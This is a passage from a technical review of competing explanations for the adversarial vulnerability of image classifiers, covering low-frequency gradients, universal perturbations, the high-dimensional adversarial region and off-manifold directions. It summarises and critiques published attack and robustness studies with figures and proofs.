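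They counted an attack as successful when the remaining perturbation had a length of at most 12.27, about six times the white-box minimum. Over 1,000 images, the restriction reduced the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. To reach an average length of 6.98, the restricted attack needed 2,926 queries on average, compared with 14,217 for the original.

Only part of this saving comes from the subspace. The original attack uses two queries per iteration, and Guo and colleagues cut this to one by fixing one of the step sizes. Measured in iterations, the median fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8. But their version also used some queries to choose a subspace. It ran several attacks in parallel, keeping between the lowest quarter and the lowest thirty-second of frequencies on each axis, and repeatedly dropped the less successful half. Attacks in larger subspaces progressed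 quickly at first but then stalled, while those in smaller subspaces started more slowly and ended with smaller perturbations.

The other attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), gives a cleaner comparison. It is score-based and estimates the gradient by random probing. Guo and colleagues kept the lowest half of frequencies on each axis, a quarter of the dimensions, for every image. The attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, within a maximum-norm budget of 0.03. The median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, while the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. The average perturbation length hardly changed, from 6.85 to 6.92.

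The restricted boundary attack also worked against two defences that alter the image before classification, JPEG compression and a reduction to 3 bits per colour value. The original attack made no progress against either. These defences remove small pixel-level changes, so the result suggests the original attack relied on such changes. Guo and colleagues also changed the top label that Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, gave a photograph of a dog, but they show this for only one image.

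Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether a smaller search space helps regardless of which frequencies it contains. They varied the frequencies available to a perturbation and attacked leading defences from a 2017 competition, both white-box and by transfer. The attacks improved only when the low frequencies remained available, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any large subspace is equally good. However, low-frequency perturbations were noticeable at the competition's budget of 16/255 in the maximum norm.

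### Where the gradient's energy lies

The strongest recent evidence against this view comes from CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gradients of four CLIP image encoders on ImageNet. They found between 5% and 11% of the gradient energy in the low frequencies and the rest in the middle and high frequencies.

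Whether this contradicts smoothness depends on how many dimensions count as low-frequency. In a related experiment, Nie and colleagues give frequencies 0–30 as an example of a low band. If the low band here is a disc of radius 30 in the two-dimensional Fourier spectrum, it contains 5.6% of the dimensions for the three encoders with 224-pixel inputs and 2.5% for the one with 336-pixel inputs. The concentration ratios are between 1.7 and 2.1. With a radius of 40, which the filter in their defence uses, the ratios fall to between 1.0 and 1.2. With either radius, these gradients are much less smooth than a ratio of 4 would imply.

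One reason may be that the encoders are vision transformers, which first divide the image into separate patches 14 to 32 pixels wide. Neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border share no output in the first layer, so the smoothing effect of overlapping kernels is missing there.

Nie and colleagues also found that an attack confined to low frequencies needed a maximum-norm budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with 2/255. An eightfold increase would make many attacks visible. But the increase is still compatible with some concentration, because a randomly oriented subspace with 5.6% of the dimensions would need about 15 times the unrestricted budget, by the same estimate that gave a little under 40 times for 1%.

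Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, avoided the problem of band size by testing one frequency at a time. They divided images into small blocks, applied the DCT to each, and added noise of a fixed size to a single frequency in every block. On a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, noise at higher frequencies tended to increase the loss less, with some oscillation. This is consistent with the CLIP figures because there are far fewer low frequencies than high ones, so each low frequency can matter more even though together they hold only a tenth of the energy.

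The same researchers compared starting directions for an attack on a ResNet-50. Gaussian noise reached the decision boundary at an average length of 49.4. A pattern whose signs came from noise with the image's frequency profile reached it at 28.9. By the rule for random noise, this difference in length corresponds to a concentration ratio of about 3.

Adversarial training may also make input gradients smoother. Some attackers randomly resize and pad the image each time they compute a gradient. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) reports that this reduces the gradient's variance only where the gradient is noisy, and that adversarially trained models have little noise left to average away. This is only indirect evidence of smoothness, because noise in this sense is not the same as high-frequency content.

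Evidence is mixed on whether networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that make up most of an image's content. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared each frequency's effect on the loss with how much that frequency varies in clean images. For brightness, the correlation was 0.81 for the vision transformer and 0.70 for the adversarially trained network, but only 0.03 for the ResNet-50. For the two colour channels, it was above 0.9 for the ResNet-50 and negative for the adversarially trained network. An attacker can therefore benefit from smooth gradients even when the frequency content of images does not predict a network's sensitivity.

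## Third view: a few gradient directions recur across images

The third explanation is that the gradients at different images share directions. This is a stronger claim than smoothness, because two smooth gradients can be perpendicular to each other. The most striking evidence for it is that adding a single fixed pattern can change a network's label for most photographs.

### One pattern for most images

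In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such patterns by going through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change the network's label for an image, they computed the smallest addition that would change it, added it to the pattern, and shrank the result to fit the size limit. They made several passes through the set, until the pattern changed the labels of enough images.

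"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet images to compute a pattern for each of six networks, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale. When added to 50,000 other images, the patterns changed the network's prediction on between 78% and 94% of them, depending on the network.

Success on other images supports the third view, because a pattern could fool the network on the images used to build it even if their gradients had nothing in common. Suppose n images have perpendicular gradients, flat boundaries and equal margins. The sum of their n smallest perturbations then reaches all n boundaries and is only √n times as long as the margin, but it would have little effect on a new image. However, a pattern built from 500 images, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

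There are probably more than a handful of shared directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built five patterns for GoogLeNet by taking the images in different orders, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Two random vectors in a 400-dimensional subspace typically have a cosine of about 0.05, so the five patterns could still lie in a subspace that small. The researchers also trained another network, VGG-F, for five more epochs on images carrying ten such patterns. A newly built pattern then fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and after a second round of training the rate was 80.0%.

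### Singular values of the boundary normals

To measure how much the directions overlap, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each image and scaled it to length 1. This vector is normal to the decision boundary, because the shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle. When the boundary is flat, the normal lies along the input gradient.

They then made the normals for n images the columns of a matrix N. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … show how unevenly the normals spread over the possible directions. Each column has length 1, so the squared singular values add up to n, and

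(σ₁² + … + σ_k²)/n

is the normals' average energy share in the span of the first k singular vectors. No other k-dimensional subspace has a higher average. If all the normals were parallel, σ₁² would equal n and the other singular values would be zero.

For CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, the singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. The researchers plotted both curves but did not report the share of energy in the first k singular vectors for any k. To test the leading subspace, they drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images that they had not used to compute N. The vector had a length of 2,000, about 4% of an average image's length, and fooled the network on nearly 38% of the images. A random vector of the same length from the full space fooled it on 10%, and the optimised universal perturbation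 fooled it on 85%.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the gradient the 100 dimensions hold. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. Dividing that length by √d, or 388, gives a typical margin of about 52. A random vector of length 2,000 in the subspace has a typical component of 200ρ along the gradient, but it points away from the boundary at half the images. With a flat boundary between two classes, the vector would fool the network on about 40% of images if the subspace held the whole gradient, and on about 30% if it held a quarter of the gradient's energy.

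The observed 38% does not show which is closer, because the network has 1,000 classes and some images have margins far smaller than 52. Otherwise, plain noise would not have reached 10%. But even a quarter of the energy in 100 dimensions would give a concentration ratio of nearly 400. The subspace in which Li and colleagues found a quarter of the energy has about 9,400 dimensions and a ratio of 4, and no subspace of that size could have a ratio above 16.

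### Shared directions in which the boundary bends

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues later asked, in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), whether recurring normals are enough to explain universal perturbations. Their first theorem assumes that each image has a flat boundary at distance r and that all the normals lie in one m-dimensional subspace. Under these assumptions, there is a vector of length at most r√(em)/δ, where e ≈ 2.718, that changes the label of a share 1 − δ of images when either added or subtracted.

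The proof uses a random vector from the m-dimensional subspace. Its component along any given normal is typically 1/√m of its length, so a vector with length of order √m times the distance to the boundary crosses most boundaries. If random vectors succeed on a share 1 − δ of images on average, at least one vector succeeds on that share or more. For 80% of images, the bound on the vector's length is 82 times the distance to the boundary when m = 100, and about 3,200 times when the subspace is the whole 150,528-dimensional space.

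A linear classifier with C classes satisfies the assumption with m = C − 1, because each normal is the difference between two of its C weight vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the normals of deep networks usually need more dimensions than there are classes. This makes the bound too large to explain universal perturbations as small as the ones they had found, so they looked for an explanation in curvature.

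Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from the boundary, and in some cross-section the region of its class is a disc of radius R. An attacker who moves parallel to the nearest part of the boundary leaves the disc after travelling √(2R − 1), which is about 10 for R = 50. If the boundary were flat, the same movement would never change the label. Moving in the opposite direction also works, since the disc curves away on both sides. If the boundary bends like this in the same directions at most images, one vector can change most labels. The second theorem proves this for a subspace in which the boundary curves along most directions, without any assumption about the normals.

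The researchers found such a subspace for LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10 by averaging the second derivatives of the boundary function near 100 training images and taking the leading eigenvectors. Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the leading subspace of normals did worse, and the researchers concluded that curvature is the governing factor.

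That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the comparison, which tested random vectors rather than the best vector in each subspace. A random combination of normals points away from the decision boundary at many images, whereas moving either way along a curved direction can reach it. An attacker who chooses the combination can avoid much of this problem by raising the score of one class, which can fool the network on images from all other classes. The universal perturbations from 2016 similarly moved most images to a few dominant labels.

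The later paper *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that the curved directions are largely common across images. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in the subspace of shared high curvature.

The captured length ρ therefore does not fully measure how useful a subspace is. A curved direction can lead to the boundary even if the gradient at the image has no component along it. An attacker who estimates gradients from very small steps would miss this direction, but one who tries long steps along it could find the boundary.

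### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for recurring directions inside the network. They chose a hidden layer and searched for the one perturbation that changes its output most across a batch of images. If J(x) is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the input values, a small perturbation v changes the outputs by about J(x)v. The search therefore maximises

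Σ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q

over the batch, for a fixed maximum norm of v. They mostly used q = 10. The matrix for 64 images can take 30 terabytes to store, so they used a power method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors.

The connection with gradients is clearest when both norms are Euclidean. The best v is then the leading eigenvector of Σ J(xⱼ)ᵀJ(xⱼ). If the layer is a single score, J is the gradient written as a row, and the method finds the direction with the largest sum of squared gradient components across the batch. For a hidden layer, the chain rule gives the input gradient as Jᵀ times the derivatives of the score with respect to that layer's outputs. Many gradients are therefore likely to have large components along directions that J amplifies at many images, unless the affected outputs have little effect on the score.

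The table shows the fooling rate for the best layer of each network, with 64 images and a maximum-norm budget of 10 out of 255. Khrulkov and Oseledets measured these rates on 50,000 images.

| Network used to build the perturbation | Fooling rate on VGG-16 | On VGG-19 | On ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The perturbation computed from VGG-19 fooled the other two networks more often than their own perturbations did. Sixteen images gave a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19, and q = 5 gave about 63%. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the 2016 algorithm with 128 images, it reached only about 20%. With 10,000 images, however, that algorithm reached 77.8% on VGG-19.

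Layers near the input tended to give the best perturbations, and the patterns resembled edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that different networks learn similar edge detectors, which would explain why the perturbations transfer. The results are good evidence that some directions affect many images, but Khrulkov and Oseledets did not measure the singular values beyond the first or the share of the gradients' energy in those directions.

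Other researchers have worked with the gradients directly. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) looks for the input directions along which a network's output varies most, and reports an attack ratio around 20% higher than that of existing universal attacks. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) computes a universal direction from the second-moment matrix of gradients, but for networks that decode noisy transmissions, not image classifiers. *LAMP* (2026) learns a single perturbation for models that take several images and text together.

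### From recurring gradients to a fooling rate

Dohmatob and colleagues worked out what an attacker gains when gradients recur. They call a subspace V adversarially (α, δ)-viable if its captured length is at least α on all but a fraction δ of images. Their analysis covers two-class classifiers and counts only images that start on one particular side of the boundary.

A random subspace is viable with α slightly below √(k/d), in line with the bounds from Fawzi and colleagues. A subspace built from the gradients can do much better. Scale the gradient at each image to length 1 and call it η. The matrix of averages of ηηᵀ has eigenvalues that add up to 1, and s_k is the sum of the k largest. Let V be the span of the corresponding eigenvectors. For any α below √s_k, the theorem states that V captures less than α of the gradient's length on at most a share

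(1 − s_k)/(1 − α²)

of images. The proof takes two lines:

1. The average of ρ² over images is s_k, so the average of the missed energy, 1 − ρ², is 1 − s_k.
2. Where ρ is below α, the missed energy is above 1 − α². By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative can exceed a level b on at most a share of images equal to its average divided by b.

For s_k = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the share is 0.1/0.75, or about 13%, so the subspace captures at least half of the gradient's length on about 87% or more of images. The guarantee is this strong because half the length is a quarter of the energy, and the subspace captures 90% of the energy on average. With s_k = 0.5, up to 67% of images could fall short, so the theorem is informative only when the leading eigenvalues make up most of the total.

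A large captured length is useful only if the gradient remains a good guide over the length of the attack. The smoothness condition of Dohmatob and colleagues is that moving a distance s changes the gradient by at most Ls, for some constant L. They also require the gradient to have a length of at least β on all but a share γ of images. For an (α, δ)-viable subspace and a Euclidean budget ε of at most αβ/L, the fooling rate is then at least

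P(margin ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ.

The factor of 2 allows for curvature. If the score were linear, moving a distance ε against the gradient's projection onto V would lower it by ρ‖∇f‖ε. Changes in the gradient can reduce this drop by at most Lε²/2, which is no more than half the drop when ε is at most ρ‖∇f‖/L. The score therefore falls by at least ρ‖∇f‖ε/2, which is enough to reach zero if the margin is at most ρε/2.

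Continuing the example, suppose that 90% of images have a margin of at most a quarter of the budget and that no gradient is too short. The bound then guarantees a fooling rate of about 77%. Increasing the budget eventually stops improving the guarantee, because the gradient may change too much over longer distances.

Networks with ReLU units do not satisfy this condition. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the network's gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off. Dohmatob and colleagues give a second bound for networks whose gradient changes by at most θ within some radius. The printed version replaces α/2 with 1 − θ/(αβ), which cannot be right, because with θ = 0 an attacker in a badly aligned subspace would do as well as an unrestricted one. The proof leads to α − θ/β, which depends on the alignment.

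The experiments are a limited test of the third view. The only trained image classifier was a LeNet that distinguished the MNIST digits 0 and 8, with d = 784. The researchers computed gradients at 1,000 examples and used only the top eigenvector as the attack direction. Its eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget and stayed above the theoretical bound. But a linear classifier for two digits has just one gradient direction, so a dominant eigenvector is least surprising when there are only two classes. The experiments do not show how s_k grows with k for a network with many classes.

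The proof also defines the eigenvectors differently from the experiments. It uses the average of ηηᵀ, whereas the experiments are described as subtracting the mean gradient direction first. If every gradient pointed the same way, subtracting the mean would leave nothing, even though one direction would capture everything. The theorem still holds after the subtraction, because V captures at least as much energy as the remaining eigenvalues imply, but V may no longer be the best subspace.

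Dohmatob and colleagues also show that universal perturbations can exist without recurring gradients. If the images of a class filled a ball evenly, most of them would lie near its surface, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is there. In 150,528 dimensions, adding any fixed vector 1% as long as the ball's radius would move at least 85% of the images outside the ball. Photographs do not behave this way, since random vectors with 4% of an average image's length fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images in the 2016 test.

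### Low rank at a single image

Liu and colleagues bound the dimension of perturbations at one image by the number of classes, C, because the Jacobian of the scores has one row per class. The input gradient of any loss computed from the scores is a weighted sum of these rows, so it lies in the Jacobian's row space.

This is true of every differentiable classifier, so it is not evidence that directions recur. With 1,000 classes, the row spaces at 151 images would together span all 150,528 dimensions if they shared no directions.

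Liu and colleagues extend the argument to attacks that take many steps. Each step lies in a row space of at most C dimensions, but that space changes as the attack alters the image, so the steps together can span more than C dimensions. Attacks with a maximum-norm budget often use only the signs of the gradient, and the resulting vector generally lies outside the row space.

Their singular-value test, in which the median length rose from 2.27 to 2.44, concerns the rank of each perturbation as an image. For a 224 by 224 colour channel, the top 20% is about 45 of the 224 singular values. Their proposal for saving memory in adversarial training uses the same kind of rank, since it stores each m by n channel as the product of an m by r matrix and an r by n matrix.

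A grid of rank 45 is still far from low-dimensional. Its two factors have 45 × 448 entries, but 45² of these are redundant, which leaves 45 × (448 − 45) = 18,135 free parameters, compared with 50,176 for an unrestricted grid. The grids of rank 45 also do not form a subspace, because the sum of two of them can have rank 90. Even perturbations of rank 1 can together span the whole space, since a perturbation that changes a single pixel has rank 1. Low rank does not imply smoothness either, since a checkerboard also has rank 1.

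The increase from 2.27 to 2.44 should also be compared with a baseline. Discarding singular values shortens a perturbation, so the researchers presumably scaled the result up until it changed the label again, which would explain the longer median. If the boundary is flat, the ratio of the two medians implies that the top 20% of singular values held about 87% of the energy. For a grid of independent random numbers, the top 20% hold about 54%, and the same procedure would raise the median to about 3.1. Adversarial perturbations are therefore simpler than noise, but by much less than the comparison with 100% suggests.

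### Seven directions computed from the weights

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) tested more directly whether a small subspace matters at each image. They computed a few sensitive directions from a network's weights, without differentiating with respect to the input. For each layer of ReLU units, they took the part of the signal that the units remove and multiplied it by the transposed weights of all earlier layers, which gives one direction in input space.

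Johnson and Rim's network, a small convolutional classifier for MNIST, has three such layers. Rewriting its two max-pooling layers as ReLU operations added four more, for a total of seven directions in a 784-dimensional input space. They ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, limiting each perturbation's Euclidean length to 10% of the image's. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of test images. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part that lay in a random seven-dimensional subspace reduced it only to 25.42%, the median of five trials.

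The random control shows that these seven directions matter far more than their number would suggest. A random subspace of this size holds about 0.9% of the energy on average, yet removing that much undid about a tenth of the successful attacks. Many of the perturbations must have barely crossed the boundary, so that losing a small part was enough to undo them. The fall to 9.20% therefore doesn't mean that the seven directions held two thirds of each perturbation.

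Attacks along the directions themselves worked less well. Johnson and Rim moved each image along one direction at a time, by up to three times the AutoAttack budget, and changed the label on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. They point out that the network amplifies changes along these directions, which do not always lead to the boundary.

The seven directions differ from image to image because they depend on which units the image activates. A query attacker can't compute them without the weights and activations. The experiment also covers only MNIST and doesn't compare the subspaces at different images, which is necessary to support the third view.

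## Fourth view: the adversarial region is itself high-dimensional

Salvatore and colleagues hold that every image lies close to every class because the class regions are so large. The geometry is sound, but it is difficult to show that it applies to photographs.

### Why a large region is close to almost every point

If a region fills at least half of the cube of all images whose d values lie between 0 and 1, the share of the cube further than ε from that region is at most e^(−πε²), whatever the input dimension d. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, extend the argument to smaller regions. If a region fills a share V of the cube, the points within about √(ln(1/V)/π) of it fill at least half the cube.

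For a class that fills a thousandth of the cube, that distance is 1.48. At least 99.9% of all points in the cube lie within twice that distance, about 2.97, of the class. In 150,528 dimensions, two random points are typically 158 apart, and a perturbation of length 2.97, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2/255.

Almost every point in the cube is noise, however, and photographs are a negligible share of it. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) carries the result over to real classes with an extra assumption. If the images of a class are nowhere more than U times as dense as uniform noise, and the classifier assigns less than half the cube to that class, then at most a share

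U e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

of them are both correctly classified and free of adversarial examples within ε. This is informative only if U is not too large.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by fitting a box around the images of each class, with sides along the images' principal components, and writing its volume as e^(−λd). A class inside this box has a U of at least e^(λd), so the bound is informative only if the mean squared change per value exceeds about λ/π. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. For the bound to be informative, the attacker would have to change values by more than about 50% of their range in the first case and 96% in the second. Real attacks succeed with mean squared changes of around 0.0001 or less.

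The boxes are probably too small, because each class had only 300 seed photographs and the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each to get enough points. But the estimate of λ would have to be thousands of times too high for the bound to become useful. Real classes are therefore too localized for this proof. That doesn't mean a robust classifier exists, because the classes would also have to be far enough apart.

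### Measuring the region that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues measured the networks' regions directly. They started from uniform random noise, repeatedly stepped along the gradient of the log-probability of a chosen class, and clipped any value that left the range from 0 to 1. They stopped once the network gave the class a probability above 0.9, or 0.8 on ImageNet. From up to a million such samples they computed the participation ratio,

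(Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ²,

where the vᵢ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, meaning the variances along its principal directions.

For a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. On ImageNet, the ratio was more than 130,000 for the ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images.

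The participation ratio measures how evenly a region spreads across directions, not its dimension in the ordinary sense. A network's confidence varies continuously with the input, so a point with a probability above 0.9 can normally move slightly in any direction and stay above 0.9. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions whether its participation ratio is 3,060 or 10. For example, a box with one side of length 1 and 3,071 sides of length 0.001 has full dimension but a participation ratio of about 1.006. The ratio doesn't measure size either, since even a tiny ball has a ratio of 3,072.

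The sampling method also limits what we can conclude from the high ratios. For N samples of pure noise, the expected participation ratio is about d/(1 + d/N). With a million samples this is 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 on ImageNet, so noise would give nearly the reported figures without any gradient steps. We would expect this match if a standard network needs only a tiny change to noise before it confidently assigns it to a class. The optimized samples also had a flat frequency spectrum, as white noise does. The result is good evidence that noise lies close to every class, but weak evidence about the shape of the region further away.

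The same method gave CLIP similarly high ratios for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters, so the ratio doesn't depend on the prompt being meaningful.

### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model a class as a flat ellipsoid with m dimensions, centred at a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point is about

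(d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term comes from the d − m directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, so each missing direction adds 1/6. The second term is the distance left over within the ellipsoid's own dimensions.

In simulations with d = 3,072 and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The formula gives only about 11 for the full-dimensional ellipsoid, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

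A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm allows a length of at most 1.7 on CIFAR-10. The model shows how distance can fall as dimensions are added, but the remaining distance is still about four times too long for a standard attack. The model also assumes that the adversarial region is missing some dimensions. A real network's region isn't missing any, so what matters is how far it extends in each direction.

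The stronger evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. As robust accuracy increased, the participation ratio fell, to about 250 for the most robust network, and the average squared distance from noise to the class region rose from near zero to about 600. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend. In a test with the truck class, starting from natural images instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances.

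Part of the relationship between distance and participation ratio comes from the method, because samples that barely move from noise will have the participation ratio of noise. The method doesn't explain the relationship with robust accuracy, which was measured using separate attacks on real images. But most of the robust networks had adversarial training, which could lower the participation ratio and increase robustness without one causing the other.

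Samples from the most robust networks sometimes looked like their class. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the recognisable horses, dogs and deer came from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples still looked like noise. Robustness can evidently improve greatly while the participation ratio stays in the thousands.

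### The same images at higher resolution

If dimension causes vulnerability, enlarging the input should make attacks easier. Earlier comparisons of input sizes usually used different datasets, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They used three datasets: vegetable seeds, 30 kinds of food, and AI-generated images that the network had to match to one of ten generators. For each dataset they trained 64 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four resolutions and four treatments (standard training, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising).

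They then used a white-box attack to find the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the results for the most robust network at each resolution, with the corresponding Euclidean length.

| Dataset | Mean squared change at 64 pixels (millionths) | At 400 pixels | Length at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
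| Seeds | 667 | 43 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 316 | 57 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 71 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of between 6 and 23, so the researchers conclude that attacks become easier. But the input dimension rose 39-fold, so the total length of the perturbation increased. Whether the larger inputs are more vulnerable therefore depends on the measure used.

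A simple comparison helps to choose between them. If a network averaged each block of pixels in a large image and then classified the result as it would a small image, an attacker would need the same change per value at both resolutions. Attacks on the actual networks needed much less change per value at the higher resolution, so the networks had become sensitive to finer patterns. In some undefended networks, even the total length of the change fell, from 0.29 to 0.16 for a ResNet-50 on the AI-generated images.

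Attacks on the CLIP classifiers also became easier at higher image resolutions, even though these classifiers resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and the encoder therefore always had 150,528 inputs. This suggests that the network's input dimension doesn't fully explain the trend. When a 64 by 64 image is interpolated to the encoder's size, an attacker can reach only 12,288 of the encoder's input dimensions, while a 256 by 256 image gives access to nearly all of them. Part of the trend may therefore come from attackers being able to search more of these dimensions at higher resolutions.

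Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label. At 400 pixels, these needed perturbations with 1.5 to 2 times the length needed to cause any error, averaged over the target classes. Such a small difference fits the claim that every class is nearby. The researchers leave open whether this closeness comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

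### Directions in which the training images don't vary

Another group of arguments starts from the small number of dimensions in which photographs vary. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates this number as 12 to 31, depending on the method, for ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches. The estimates hardly changed when the resolution was raised from 64 to 320 pixels. Natural images lie on a surface that researchers call the image manifold, and training data provide little information about how a network should respond to movement off it.

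Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that during training the decision boundary first moves close to the whole image manifold, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The dimples can be shallow because the gradients perpendicular to the manifold are steep, but these gradients also put the boundary close to every image. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the dimpled manifold model predicts.

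The researchers also tested whether adversarial perturbations point away from the manifold. They approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and computed the directions in which each reconstruction could vary. There were 16 such directions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The table shows their results converted to energy shares and compares the length of attacks confined to these directions with the flat-boundary prediction, 1/ρ.

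| Dataset | Energy share of the perturbation along the manifold | Share for a random vector | Predicted length, relative to an unrestricted attack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is almost any vector when the manifold has so few dimensions. They were closer to perpendicular than a random vector would be only on CIFAR-10. Attacks confined to off-manifold directions needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted attacks did, which the flat-boundary rule also predicts. These measurements are compatible with the dimpled manifold model, but they don't show that networks are especially sensitive to off-manifold perturbations.

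The approximation is also rough. On ImageNet, the reconstructions were an average distance of 38.8 from the originals, while the adversarial perturbations had a length of about 0.15. The computed directions may therefore not be the ones in which the original image could naturally vary.

### Why untrained directions can keep large gradients

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of the argument for a simple network. Its score is

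f(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

summed over h neurons. The output weights uᵢ are fixed at ±1/√h, and training changes only the input weights wᵢ, which start as random vectors with a typical length of 1. All training images lie exactly in a linear subspace P, which leaves ℓ dimensions perpendicular to the data.

The proof depends on what gradient descent can change:

1. Each training step changes wᵢ by a combination of training images, and all of these lie in P.
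2. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value. Its squared length is about ℓ/d.
3. The input gradient at x is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the neurons that are active there. If a neurons are active, their perpendicular parts are nearly at right angles to one another, so their squared lengths add up to about (a/h)(ℓ/d).

By the theorem, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length at least √(aℓ/(2hd)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the neurons are active and the data leave 90% of the dimensions unused, this lower bound on the length is 0.47. The bound increases as the data occupy fewer dimensions.

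A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues prove a second theorem. They add up the perpendicular parts of the neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of the neurons with positive ones. Moving a point in the resulting direction raises the input to every negative neuron without raising the input to any positive neuron, so the score falls, and moving it the opposite way raises the score. The same line works for every point in P, and only the distance needed varies.

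This second result requires ℓ to be at least 32(h − 1)log(h²d). For an image with 150,528 values, that limits the hidden layer to about 200 neurons. Photographs also don't lie exactly in a linear subspace. On CIFAR-10, 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance, and training can still change the weights in the directions that hold the other 5%.

The mechanism depends on the leftover random weights staying large. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, both reduce the perpendicular gradient. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001, weight decay takes about 230,000 steps to shrink the leftover weights tenfold. In an experiment on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made a three-layer network more robust off the data subspace and hardly changed its robustness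 within it.

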